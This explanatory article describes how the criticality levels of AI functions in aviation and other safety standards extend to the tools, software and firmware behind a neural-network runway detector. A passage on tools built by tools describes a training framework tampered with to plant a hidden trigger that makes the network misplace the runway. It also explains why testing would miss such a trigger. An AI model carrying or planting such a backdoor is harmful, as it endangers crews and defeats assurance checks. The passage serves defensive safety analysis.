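# How an AI function's criticality level passes to the software, firmware and development tools behind it

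## What a criticality level is and how an AI function gets one

Engineers who build aircraft, cars, spacecraft and industrial plant grade each function of a system by the harm its failure could cause. This grade, the function's criticality level, determines how rigorously they must develop whatever carries out the function. On an airliner, passenger entertainment has the lowest level and primary flight control has the highest. An AI function is a task that a trained model carries out, such as finding a runway in a camera image, and it gets its level the same way as any other function. But a long sequence of programs produces the trained model, most of which never run on the aircraft, and it is difficult to decide how far back in that sequence the level applies.

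### From failure to level

The FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, describes the procedure in some detail in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes. The procedure starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the functions of the aeroplane and its systems, identify how each could fail, work out the consequences for the aeroplane and the people in or near it, and classify those consequences by severity.

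One example is a camera-based runway detector. A camera films the approach, a neural network marks the runway in each frame, and a display shows the crew where the aeroplane is relative to the runway. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists vision-based landing among the typical airborne uses of neural networks.

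The detector can fail by going blank, by placing the runway slightly to the left of where it lies, or by marking a parallel taxiway as the runway. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that failure includes malfunction and unintended function as well as loss of function. The effect of a failure depends on the phase of flight, the weather and what the crew can see for themselves. A wrong marking that is a nuisance at altitude on a clear day is more serious close to the ground in mist.

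The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes of severity. A condition with no safety effect may inconvenience passengers. A minor condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases workload, possibly with injuries. A hazardous condition may overload the crew so much that they can't be relied on to do their tasks accurately, or it may seriously or fatally injure a small number of people. A catastrophic condition causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. According to DASA, Australia's military aviation regulator, the worst credible condition determines the criticality level.

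Suppose the crew check the detector against the airport's radio landing beam and have time to break off the approach. If the detector misplaces the runway, they lose a significant part of their safety margin. That is a major failure condition, which corresponds to level C on aviation's scale from A to E. (Level C is also the limit in the draft aviation standard for machine learning.) If the same network, with the same weights, instead steers an autopilot landing in fog with no other source to check it against, the worst case is a crash that kills everyone aboard, and the level is A.

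The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European space standards body, gives a similar example. A model estimates a lunar lander's distance from the surface, and that estimate determines when the boosters fire. Firing too early wastes fuel, which the lander can survive with enough margin, but firing too late causes a crash, which the handbook rates "critical", the second-highest severity. The worse of these two failure modes determines the function's grade.

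Neither example requires anyone to examine the model's internals, and the model's sophistication or opacity does not change its criticality level. ECSS notes that engineers can do this failure analysis without knowing how the model will work internally. It classes machine learning components like traditional software, though it does not offer its handbook for the top category, A. The FAA likewise treats aeroplane-level failure conditions as independent of how the functions are implemented.

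A grade can be wrong if the analysis behind it is flawed. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. More rigorous coding would not have helped. If engineers grade a function too low, it will receive only the care that the low grade requires.

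### Function level and item level

Aviation assigns levels in two stages. The function gets a functional development assurance level, and each piece of hardware or software that implements it gets an item development assurance level. According to *ARP 4754A Introduction*, a guide by the consultancy Patmos Engineering to the industry guideline for developing aircraft and systems, the function level is assigned during the aircraft-level safety assessment. The item level then determines which objectives apply under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, and DO-254, its counterpart for electronic hardware.

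The detector's function is to show the crew where the runway is, and its items include the camera's electronics and the software that runs the network. An item usually starts at its function's level, but designers can sometimes lower that level by adding independent backups. Under the FAA's *AC 20-174*, the applicant proposes and justifies the function's and items' levels in the certification plan, and the regulator has to agree to them.

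The guidelines behind this are still changing. The industry body SAE International replaced ARP4754A with *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* in 2023 and followed it with a clarification notice in June 2026. The companion guideline on safety assessment, ARP4761A, gained an appendix on assigning the two levels, according to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*.

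Because a training framework on a server is not part of the aircraft, as an item is, the two-stage scheme gives it neither a function level nor an item level. Any level it has must come from another rule.

### Five schemes side by side

Other industries have their own scales, and the same letter can mean different things. Level A is the most demanding for aircraft and spacecraft but the least demanding of the four levels for cars.

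| Scheme | Field | Levels, most demanding first | What decides the level | What the level sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | A, B, C, D, E | Severity of the failure condition | Number of objectives, and how many need independent checking |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL D, C, B, A | Severity of injury, exposure to the situation, and how well the driver can control it | Recommended methods and independence of review |
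| IEC 61508 | Industrial control and protection | SIL 4, 3, 2, 1 | Risk reduction that the safety function must deliver | A failure target for the function, and recommended techniques for its software |
| ECSS | European space projects | A, B, C, D | Severity, with a step down where a compensating provision exists | Which software requirements apply |
| MIL-STD-882E | US defence | Index 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Severity combined with the software's degree of control | Analysis and testing tasks |

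The automotive scheme assigns automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) based on a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability, which includes how easily the driver can avoid harm. A hazard with the worst rating on all three gets ASIL D, and each one-step improvement in any of them lowers the level by one, until ordinary quality management is enough. IEC 61508 assigns safety integrity levels (SILs) to protective functions, such as shutting a valve when pressure rises too far. Its failure targets are numerical. For example, a SIL 3 function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours.

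The compensating provision in the ECSS row is hardware, other software or an operating procedure that prevents or limits the harm if the function fails.

*MIL-STD-882E* is the most explicit about autonomy. It sorts software into five control categories. Category 1 software acts with no chance for anyone to intervene safely, while category 2 software leaves time for an independent mechanism or an operator to step in. Category 3 software has redundant, independent protection around it. Category 4 software only informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap, and category 5 software has no safety role. Where the worst outcome is catastrophic, categories 1 and 2 both give an index of 1, category 3 gives 2 and category 4 gives 3. At index 1, the programme must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index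 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing.

If a programme leaves index 1 tasks undone, it records the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. This matters for AI because some of those tasks may not be achievable. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, written for the US Navy, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) judge that the code-level analysis at index 1 would likely be impossible for a trained model. Their main advice is to reduce the model's authority until the function gets a less critical index.

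It would be a mistake to translate levels between these schemes by matching words. The FAA reserves "catastrophic" for two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. A single death is enough under ECSS and *MIL-STD-882E*. In the 2012 text of the American standard, so is a loss of $10 million with nobody hurt. (The Department of Defense issued a first change to that text in September 2023, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety*.)

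### What a level buys

In aviation, the level determines which objectives apply, and objectives are requirements that developers must show they have met. *DO-178C Guidance*, from Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, lists 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. It lists 33 objectives at level A, 21 at B, 8 at C and 5 at D that require independence, meaning that the people who check the software did not develop it.

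Moving from level B to A adds only two objectives, but twelve more must be satisfied independently. Moving from D to C adds 36 objectives, and this is the step that causes problems for machine learning. Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating a trained network as a set of low-level requirements, the detailed statements from which programmers write code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so on their analysis a network can satisfy it under existing rules. Level C does have them and requires developers to trace each low-level requirement to a higher one, but nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a purpose.

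Level C also requires developers to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. The same paper cites a finding that one randomly chosen input ran 100% of a network's code. This happens because every image passes through the same multiplications and additions. The detector's developers can therefore collect complete and valid coverage evidence for the code, but that evidence is of almost no use for judging what the network has learned.

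A software level is not a measured failure rate. The two are easy to confuse, partly because tables of software levels, such as Rapita Systems', often print a probability beside each letter. Those probabilities apply to the failure condition. The FAA expects a major condition to occur at a rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less, a hazardous one 10⁻⁷ and a catastrophic one 10⁻⁹. Engineers can calculate the contribution of hardware that wears out because they have data on how often such parts fail, but they have no comparable data for design mistakes in software. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* states that the industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, and *MIL-STD-882E* rules out estimating software reliability the way engineers do for hardware.

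Complex systems have too many states for every one to be tested, so the FAA accepts development assurance, which is the planned and systematic work of finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. The work must be more rigorous where a failure would have more severe effects. The developers of level C software have met 62 objectives, but nobody has shown that the software fails less than once in 100,000 hours.

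Testing a trained model on images does yield an error rate, but that rate holds for images like those in the test set and is not a per-hour figure for real approaches. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes a related gap in training, where some error comes from the choice of training set because it is only a sample of the inputs a model may receive.

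The objectives have a good historical record. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft that came from a failure to verify the implementation against its requirements, even though the methods are mostly code review, static analysis and testing. It is less clear why those methods suffice. DO-178C leaves the argument implicit, and NASA researchers working for the FAA had to reconstruct it in a project called Explicate '78. The record also comes from software whose workings engineers understood. For machine learning, Bloomfield and Rushby think the available black-box tests give very low confidence. They distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment, and a software level mainly serves to increase that confidence.

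### Verification, qualification and certification

Verification checks that a product meets its requirements. Engineers verify the runway detector by running it on recorded approaches and comparing its accuracy with the requirement. Validation checks that the requirements themselves are right, and Bloomfield and Rushby trace the causes of modern aircraft failures to this step.

Qualification has two meanings in this field. Equipment qualification shows that a device will survive the vibration, heat and electrical interference it will meet in service. Tool qualification shows that engineers can rely on a tool for a stated use without fully checking its output by other means. For example, there is little reason to qualify a program that converts the detector's network into another format if somebody checks every converted network completely. Otherwise, the case for trusting the converted network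 depends partly on the converter.

Certification, in the strict sense, is the authority's approval of the whole product. The FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and it considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane, so no neural network or training framework is certified in this sense. The authority and the manufacturer first settle which regulations apply, and the manufacturer then proposes how to show compliance. Delseny and colleagues use "certification" more broadly, to include cases with no external authority.

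### The runway detector and its chain

Before the level C detector can mark a runway in flight, its developers have to collect images, train the network, move it onto the aircraft's computer and test it. The programs involved, roughly in the order in which their work enters the product, are these:

1. **Recording scripts** save camera frames from real flights together with the aeroplane's position and the time.
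2. The **simulator** generates artificial approaches, for instance in weather or at airports that the flights did not cover.
3. The **labelling tool** lets people mark the runway in each frame, which gives the network the answers it will learn from.
4. The **splitting script** sorts the labelled frames into a set for training and a set that the developers hold back for testing.
5. The **training framework** is a general-purpose program library that adjusts the network's weights until its output comes close to the labels.
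6. The **converter** rewrites the trained network in a format that suits the aircraft's computer, often with less precise numbers.
7. The **compiler** translates the converted network and the code around it into instructions for the target processor.
8. The **inference library** supplies the routines that do the network's arithmetic in flight.
9. The **processor firmware** is the low-level code that starts the processor and controls its hardware.
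10. The **test harness** feeds the held-back frames to the finished detector, compares its answers with the labels and records the results.

Only the inference library and the firmware are installed on the aircraft, along with the compiled network, and the item levels described above cover them. The other eight programs stay on the ground, so a hazard assessment that starts from what the aircraft does misses them. For its failure analysis, ECSS assumes that the training phase raises no safety-relevant issues, and it treats the trained model as the smallest unit worth examining.

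That assumption simplifies the analysis, but it is hard to reconcile with the chain. If the labelling tool shifts every mark ten pixels to the left, the network will learn to place every runway ten pixels too far left. The test harness will still score the detector as accurate, because the same tool labelled the held-back frames.

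## The argument for holding everything behind an AI function to its level

The labelling tool's ten-pixel error would put the runway in the wrong place on the crew's display, even though the tool is used only on the ground. One way to guard against such errors is to extend the function's criticality level to everything behind it. In the strict form of this same-level rule, developers must qualify everything they use to build, test or run an AI function at the function's own level. For the level C runway detector, that means a level C labelling tool, training framework, compiler and test harness. If the same network steered an autopilot landing in fog, they would all have to meet level A. In the graded form, developers start from the function's level and adjust it for each item, based on how the item can go wrong and whether a later step would catch the error.

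The argument for the strict form has four premises:

1. The function's level reflects the worst credible harm from its failure.
2. A fault in a supporting item can reach the function.
3. No later step is certain to catch the fault.
4. The rigour of the work should match the harm.

All four premises seem to hold for the labelling tool. Its error can cause the failure that set the level, the error enters the network through the labels, and the test harness misses it. But each premise fails for some other items.

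### Faults that cause only a milder failure

In aviation, a function's worst failure condition sets its level, but some of the items behind it can cause only milder ones. Suppose a power-management program can switch the detector off but has no access to its markings. If the program fails, the crew see a blank display and fly the approach without it. Marking the runway in the wrong place is worse, because the crew may trust the marking. The strict form would still give the program the level set by that worse failure, which it cannot cause.

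Developers have to prove that an item is limited in this way. They can't prove this for a training framework, because it sets every weight and so can cause any failure the network is capable of.

Lowering an item's level can also count the same protection twice. The detector is level C partly because the crew check it against the radio landing beam. If its developers argue that the converter needs less scrutiny because the crew would notice a misplaced runway, they count that check twice. The same applies to car functions, whose levels already allow for the driver's ability to avoid harm, and to European space functions with a compensating provision. Only a protection not already counted in the hazard assessment can justify a lower level for an item.

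### Routes into the function

A fault can affect the function only if it has a route into it, and on the aircraft that route may be a shared processor. Maintenance-logging software has nothing to do with finding runways, but if it runs on the same processor as the network, it could overwrite the network's weights in memory or delay its answers. Under NASA's *Software Safety Standard* (2013), which the agency replaced in 2020, software was safety-critical if it shared a processor with safety-critical software and was not logically separated from it. If developers partitioned the processor and verified the partition, this rule covered only the partitioning software.

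Programs on the ground affect the function through files. A development tool, such as the converter, produces part of the product, so a fault in it can insert an error. A verification tool, such as the test harness, only produces evidence about the product, so a fault in it can hide an error but not insert one. NASA made much the same distinction when it told projects to assess whether a tool could inject hazardous errors or allow them. A program that books time on the training cluster can neither insert nor hide an error, so there is no reason to apply the same-level rule to it.

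A tool's errors can also reach the product less obviously, through people's decisions. Suppose an engineer trains five networks and picks one from a chart of their accuracy. The charting program adds nothing to the product, but a mislabelled line could still put the wrong network on the aircraft. NASA, which also sorts its software into classes A to F by use, does not let software in class E, the lowest class for engineering software, inform technical decisions about operational systems.

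### Checks that come later

No check is certain to catch every fault, so the third premise is true if taken literally. But qualification doesn't provide certainty either, and a level C tool may still contain errors.

Comparing the two as barriers is more useful. If a tool makes an error with probability *p*, and a later check misses a fraction *m* of such errors, the chance of an undetected error is *p* × *m*. A check that misses one error in ten reduces the risk tenfold. NASA called the likelihood of a software hazard "most often an educated guess", so the formula is only a guide to reasoning, but it shows why independence matters. With the shifted labels, the check misses every such error (*m* = 1) because the test labels are shifted too.

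The developers can check the labels independently if they know the camera's angle well enough. The recording scripts save the aeroplane's position, and airports publish surveyed runway coordinates, so the developers can calculate where the runway's corners should appear in each frame and compare the result with the labels. This comparison would reveal a constant ten-pixel shift. The labelling tool would then need less scrutiny, but the program that does the geometry would need more, because the developers would be relying on it to justify trusting the labels. This is still worthwhile if that program is short and easy to test.

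### The same level need not mean the same tasks

The fourth premise is the most plausible, but it doesn't establish that a script needs the same objectives as flight code. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), the current version, gives examples of flight-code objectives. Tests of safety-critical software must achieve full modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Each component must have a cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through its code, of 15 or lower. Developers who can't meet one of these requirements must explain why in a risk assessment. The software must also start in a known safe state, reject commands whose order could cause a hazard, and require two separate operator actions to override it.

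The splitting script only sorts frames into two folders. It has no safe state and no operator to override it. Its developers could meet the coverage and complexity limits in an afternoon, but they would learn little about the error that matters most, which is putting consecutive frames from one approach in both the training set and the test set. Those frames are almost identical, so the network would be tested on images it had practically seen before, and its score would be too high.

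A better objective is that no approach may contribute frames to both sets, which a separate program checks by counting the overlaps after every run. This is less work than the flight-code objectives and gives better evidence. Equal criticality therefore requires equal confidence in the result, but the tasks can differ. DO-178C applies this principle by requiring a qualified tool to give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. NASA's *SWE-023*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, likewise advises matching the depth of safety work to the risk.

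The strict form also has a problem with the training framework, which was written by people outside the project who kept no level C development records. The detector's developers could write their own framework and keep those records, but it might easily contain more mistakes than the public one, which has many more users to find them.

The strict form is simpler, since nobody has to work out how each item can go wrong. The graded form depends on that analysis, and developers who are short of time have a reason to conclude that an item is harmless. It is safer to start each item at the function's level and require a written reason for every reduction than to start at zero and require a reason for every increase.

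### Who states the rule

NASA's 2013 standard came close to the strict form. Its "litmus test" had six clauses, and software that met any one was safety-critical. One clause covered software that fully or partly verifies a safety-critical system, and it gave models and simulations as examples. That would include the detector's test harness and probably its simulator. Another clause covered software that processes data leading directly to safety decisions, which a note extended to all software that acquires, alters, stores or transmits such data. The word "directly" probably excludes training images, because they affect safety decisions only through the network's weights. If they did count, the recording scripts, labelling tool and splitting script would all be safety-critical.

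*Software Safety Litmus Test* (Drude, 2016), an e-mail by a contractor at a NASA centre, shows how the test could be presented to a project team. Drude lists the six clauses and asks the recipient whether the software meets them, but leaves out the standard's notes and its second step. A reader could therefore have concluded that a test simulator needed the same treatment as flight code.

In that second step, NASA graded the software by its degree of control and by the severity and likelihood of the hazard. For a catastrophic hazard rated "possible", the middle of five likelihood ratings, software with autonomous control got priority 2 on a scale from 1 (highest) to 7 (lowest) and had to meet every requirement of the standard. Test scripts, which NASA put in the lowest control category, got priority 4, and projects could tailor the requirements for them. If the hazard was "unlikely", the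 scripts got priority 5, and projects mainly had to record the assessment and repeat it when the software changed.

The lowest category could also include "software that creates algorithms for safety critical data used by other software". That fairly describes a training framework, although NASA was probably not thinking of one. The rating seems much too low for a training framework, which sets every weight before the system operates. NASA classified software by what it controls during operation, when the framework controls nothing.

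The 2022 standard has a narrower definition of safety-critical software:

| Clause in the 2013 test | In the 2022 definition? | Where NASA now deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes or contributes to a hazard | Yes | The definition |
| Controls or mitigates a hazard | Yes, spread over four criteria | The definition |
| Processes safety-critical commands | No | A question in the handbook's guidance on hazard analysis |
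| Shares a processor without separation | No | A design analysis that must confirm isolation |
| Processes data that lead directly to safety decisions | No | A question in the handbook's guidance on hazard analysis |
| Verifies or validates a safety-critical system | No | A question in the handbook's guidance, plus validation of tools, models and simulations |

The questions come from NASA's *SWE-205*, the handbook page on identifying safety-critical software. Verification software used to be safety-critical because of its function, but engineers now ask whether a defect in it could generate a hazard. This wording could exclude a test harness that passes a bad network, since an engineer could reasonably say that the hazard was already in the network. The handbook is not entirely consistent on this, because its page on software classes still counts verifying safety-critical software as a safety-critical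 function.

NASA partly fills the gap with separate requirements. Projects must validate and accredit (officially accept for a specific purpose) the tools they need to develop software, and the models, simulations and analysis tools they need to qualify flight software. The standard also lists compiler errors, faults in automatic code generators and simulator defects among the possible causes of hazards, so a tool can still count as safety-critical if the hazard analysis traces a hazard to it.

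NASA is stricter about third-party software in the product itself, requiring projects to test embedded commercial and open-source components to the same level as custom-written ones for the same use. For the detector, this would cover the inference library but not the training framework.

NASA's software classes also depend on use. According to NASA, a flight simulator that helps controllers decide whether to abort a crewed launch is class A, and a simulation that produces landing parameters for an uncrewed probe is class B. A simulator used only to test class A software during development is class C, and build-management systems are class D. NASA lists file format converters as an example of class E, but that class cannot include safety-critical software, so the detector's converter might not belong there.

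Outside NASA, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for safety engineers, distinguishes an algorithm, such as a neural network, from a computation in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B). A computation also includes the hardware and the supporting software, such as machine learning development frameworks. The objectives for the runway detector therefore also cover its training framework.

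SCSC-153B uses the graded form but leaves users to design their own scheme. It discusses how techniques might vary with criticality and gives a two-level example, but does not prescribe a fixed set of tasks for supporting software at each level. Users are expected to show that they have met the objectives, though they may argue from evidence that a particular objective needs only superficial attention in their case. The club also cautions that its objectives are not yet "proven through use".

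The US Army has so far named the items without assigning them a level. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a 2024 briefing by Mutuel from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, reports that the office has begun updating its software safety regulation to address AI. A list of topics that appears to be part of this update includes firmware, the use of tools and models, databases and datasets, and ready-made items. The update is also meant to change how engineers determine the level of rigour. Mutuel separately raises a safety concern about the independence of the models for training and testing, and a lack of this independence is what lets the shifted labels through.

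### A text editor, a random-number generator and a driver

The strict form of the rule covers items at the edge of the chain as fully as the converter, so those items are a good test of it.

The **text editor** used to write the splitting script could corrupt a line when saving the file and so spoil the test set. NASA listed editors among the tools that can introduce hazards. But the editor's whole output is a readable file that colleagues can review, and the overlap count would expose the error that matters most. Holding the editor to level C would therefore add little, provided that reviewers don't view the file in the same editor, which could display text that differs from what it saved.

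A **random-number generator** needs a different answer for each use. The training framework uses it to choose the network's starting weights and the order of the images. No particular choice is correct, and if a poor generator produces a poor network, the test should show it. The simulator might use the same generator to choose the weather. If a defect stops it from producing the values that stand for dense fog, and the developers draw both training and test images from the simulator, the network will be neither trained nor tested on dense fog, and its test score will still look fine. It therefore makes sense to require a check on the spread of simulated weather, rather than to assign a single level to the generator.

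The driver on the training cluster lets the training framework use the cluster's graphics processors. If it occasionally gets a multiplication wrong, the error enters the weights, so the driver can affect the AI function even though it never flies. However, the test harness evaluates the finished weights, however they were produced. An accidental arithmetic error could produce a network that does well on the held-back frames and badly elsewhere, but so can ordinary training, and the developers need to test for that anyway.

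The driver matters more if the final test runs on the same cluster, because one fault could affect both the network and its score. The developers can avoid this by testing on the aircraft's own computer. NASA already requires projects to validate software on the target platform or in a high-fidelity simulation.

### Tools built by tools

The strict form of the argument has no natural stopping point. If the compiler behind a level A function must be level A, so must the compiler that built it, and the one before that. The operating systems those compilers ran on would also have to be level A, as would the programs that engineers used to design the processors.

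Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that an old compiler can affect the software built after it. Thompson described a compiler that inserted a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would find this trick, so Thompson added a second one. Whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it inserted both tricks into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete them from the source, and every later compiler built from the altered one would still contain them, even though they no longer appeared in the source code.

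In practice, standards go no further back than the tool that the project uses. NASA treated bought tools as black boxes because vendors seldom reveal how they develop them. Projects checked a tool's inputs, outputs, version and limits, and considered what would happen if it did not perform as advertised. Under the 2022 standard, accreditation likewise covers a tool's specific purpose, not the tools used to build it. For automatically generated code, NASA requires projects to validate the generator and to verify the code to the same standards as handwritten code. The checks on the final code can then also catch errors that came from earlier tools.

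This is a reasonable place to stop for accidental faults. A mistake in a compiler's distant ancestor would have to damage the flight code unnoticed while leaving every later compiler able to pass its tests, which is possible but unlikely. Thompson's compiler passed on its hidden changes undetected because it was deliberately designed to do so.

A higher criticality level for the tool may not help against deliberate tampering, because ordinary tests don't look for a hidden trigger. Someone could alter a training framework so that the detector misplaces the runway only when a certain painted mark is in view, and the held-back frames would almost certainly not contain that mark. Engineers can check a suspect compiler by building its source code with a second, unrelated compiler, using the result to build the same source again, and comparing the output bit by bit with the suspect version. A trained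 network is harder to check this way. Retraining it with another framework would not show whether the first had been altered, because even two unaltered frameworks usually produce different weights.

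## Software and firmware that run with the model

The software that runs with the network handles every frame while the crew fly the approach, unlike the tools on the ground, and aviation's ordinary item levels already cover it. It is harder to decide which software items developers should assure together with the network, which items can have a lower level, and whether a different design could lower the level of all of them.

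### From the camera to the display

A frame passes through several programs before it reaches the crew. Input processing crops and resizes it and rescales the pixel values to the range used in training. The inference library then uses a driver to send most of the network's multiplications to an accelerator, a chip that does many of them at once and has its own firmware. An output check discards markings that make no sense, such as a runway above the horizon. The operating system controls when each program runs and which memory it can use.

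| Item | Example of a fault | What the crew could see |
|---|---|---|
| Input processing | Reads unsigned pixel values as signed ones | A marking based on a picture whose brightest parts have turned dark |
| Inference library | Miscalculates layers of one particular size | A marking that is off by a different amount in each frame |
| Driver | Returns the result for an earlier frame | A marking that lags behind the view |
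| Accelerator firmware | Overwrites intermediate results under heavy load | An occasional marking in the wrong place |
| Output check | Uses the wrong limit | A bad marking, or no marking at all |
| Operating system | Runs the network half a second late | A marking that was right about 36 metres ago, at 140 knots |

The fault in the first row changes a pixel's brightness from 200 to −56. Nothing crashes, and the network still produces an answer. ECSS lists this kind of type mismatch among the failures to look for at a model's inputs and outputs, along with too much or too little data and values outside the specified range.

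Nearly all of these items can make the display show the runway in the wrong place, and only the crew's check comes after them. The hazard assessment already accounts for that check, so the strict and graded forms of the same-level rule both require level C. The case for a lower level is strongest for the output check. If it only deletes markings, a fault in it can blank the display or let another item's error through, but it can't create a wrong marking. Once the developers rely on it to catch errors, however, it needs level C.

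### The boundary of the machine learning constituent

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft aviation standard for machine learning, defines a machine learning constituent as one or more models with the data processing needed to run them, and treats them as a single unit for assurance. The idea came from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning explicitly counts the ordinary software that prepares a model's inputs and handles its outputs as part of the constituent.

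In the runway detector, the constituent therefore contains the input processing, the network, the inference library and the output check. The camera and the display are outside it. Neither definition mentions the operating system. Developers could reasonably include it in the constituent because the network can't run without it, or exclude it because it doesn't process images, but it needs level C either way.

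ECSS adopts EASA's definition but also describes the constituent as the area that the model's output might affect. Taken literally, that description would include the display and anything else that uses the marking, which seems too broad to be useful. ECSS leaves the exact boundary to the project's failure analysis.

Input processing is worth keeping inside the boundary because code that meets its requirement can still make the network perform worse. Suppose a separate team writes code to shrink each frame to 512 by 512 pixels by averaging neighbouring pixels, whereas the training scripts dropped some. Both methods meet the requirement, but thin runway edges look different after each, and the network may do worse on the averaged frames because it was not trained on any. The team would find nothing wrong by testing their code alone. EASA expects developers to test the whole constituent on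 its target computer, and again inside its subsystem with representative connections to the sensors.

The boundary also affects the level. EASA will initially accept only constituents that contain no level A or B items, and it allows no reduction in level for any item inside. If the runway function were level B, an independent backup might otherwise let developers build the network to level C, but EASA's wording seems to rule that out. These rules give developers a reason to move ordinary code outside the boundary, which would bring back the resizing problem.

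EASA plans to revisit the ban on reductions as experience grows. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed new issue of the paper that extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to advanced automation. Some researchers are already looking beyond level C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses structured arguments built from explicit premises to assess a system at the highest level.

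The draft standard allows a constituent to contain several items or to be part of a single item, as when developers compile the network into a larger display program. That whole program has one item level. Code that only draws the border of the screen would have to meet level C because it shares a program with the network. To give the border code a lower level, the developers would have to separate it from the network.

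### Sharing a computer

Separate computers are the simplest solution, but they add weight, power use and cost, so aircraft and cars often run several functions on one computer. If level D maintenance-logging software shares a processor with the level C detector, its developers can keep it at level D only by showing that its faults can't spread to the detector.

The automotive standard ISO 26262 calls this property freedom from interference. Flaherty, in *How AI impacts the qualification of safety-critical automotive software*, quotes its definition as the "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could violate a safety requirement. A cascading failure occurs when the failure of one element causes another to fail. The usual way to prevent this on a shared computer is partitioning, in which the operating system and the processor give each program its own memory and its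 own share of processing time. ISO 26262 groups possible interference under memory, timing and the exchange of information.

In **memory**, the log must be unable to overwrite the detector's weights, intermediate results or program code. The processor can enforce this by checking every access against a table of permissions that only the operating system may change. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping just the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, although flipping the lowest bit barely changes the weight.

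Trained weights are easier to protect than most data because they don't change in flight. The detector can regularly compute a checksum over them and compare it with a stored value. This doesn't work for the intermediate results, which change with every frame.

A memory error can also stay hidden for months. In June 2006, a routine command to NASA's Mars Global Surveyor orbiter wrote to the wrong memory address and corrupted the spacecraft's positioning parameters. When the orbiter used those parameters in November, it turned to an angle that overheated a battery and drained its power, and NASA lost contact. The mistake came from the ground, but a faulty onboard program with access to the same memory could have done the same damage.

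For **timing**, the log must not delay the detector. The operating system can give each program fixed time slots and stop the log when its slot ends, even if it is stuck in a loop. This is not enough on a multicore processor, because programs on different cores still compete for the connection to main memory. Neural networks are especially exposed to this because they read so much data. A network with 25 million four-byte weights has to read 100 megabytes for every frame, or two gigabytes a second at 20 frames a second, unless the weights fit in faster memory on the chip. A log that copies large files could slow the network down without touching its data. The developers therefore need to measure the network's longest running time while the other cores are as busy as possible. EASA refers them to aviation's separate guidance on multicore processors.

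**Communication** can fail when messages are lost, repeated, delayed, corrupted, out of order or from the wrong sender. Sequence numbers, time stamps, checksums and sender identifiers let the receiver detect most of these faults, but they can't detect content that was already wrong when it was sent. If level D software miscalculates the aeroplane's altitude and the detector relies on it, the message can arrive intact and on time and still cause a wrong marking. Partitioning can't prevent this, so either the altitude software has to meet level C or the detector has to check the altitude against another source.

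The same techniques can protect the rest of a system from the model. In Flaherty's article, Mark Pitchford of LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, recommends that developers confine AI algorithms to their own elements and check their output, for instance against permitted ranges. A range check would catch an estimated runway position above the horizon, but not one ten pixels too far left, because that position is still plausible.

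The partitioning software must meet the highest level of any program it separates, because a fault in it could remove the protection for all of them at once. Developers who want to keep a large log at level D are therefore assuming that a small amount of separation code is easier to assure to that highest level than the log would be.

### Accelerators without development records

A graphics processor, the obvious accelerator for a neural network, comes with firmware that schedules its work and manages its memory and power. The manufacturer typically wrote this firmware for games or data centres and supplies it without source code, requirements or test records. An aircraft developer who must show that the firmware meets level C objectives therefore has almost no evidence to present.

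Partitioning the main processor may not contain faults in accelerator firmware. Many accelerators can read and write main memory without going through the main processor's permission checks. Unless another hardware unit restricts that access, faulty firmware could overwrite the memory of a program unrelated to the network.

EASA considers its existing hardware guidance sufficient for custom chips and some off-the-shelf ones, but not for graphics processors. It concludes that these need their own guidance because their interference mechanisms are very complex and the timing of their pipelines isn't fully predictable. In the draft standard, SAE International and EUROCAE take a simpler approach and treat the hardware that supports a constituent, including graphics processors, as random hardware.

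Analysing failures as random suits a memory cell that wears out, but not firmware. A firmware bug is a design mistake that appears whenever the same conditions recur, so two identical graphics processors will show it at the same moment. If developers treat the whole device as hardware that fails at random, the analysis misses the firmware, which is the most troublesome part, unless they assure it separately as software.

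Developers could instead run the network on an ordinary processor or a programmable chip for which they can produce the evidence. This will often be slower and may require a smaller network. They could also ask the manufacturer for its records, although a company that sells millions of chips to other customers has little reason to reconstruct them for a few hundred aircraft.

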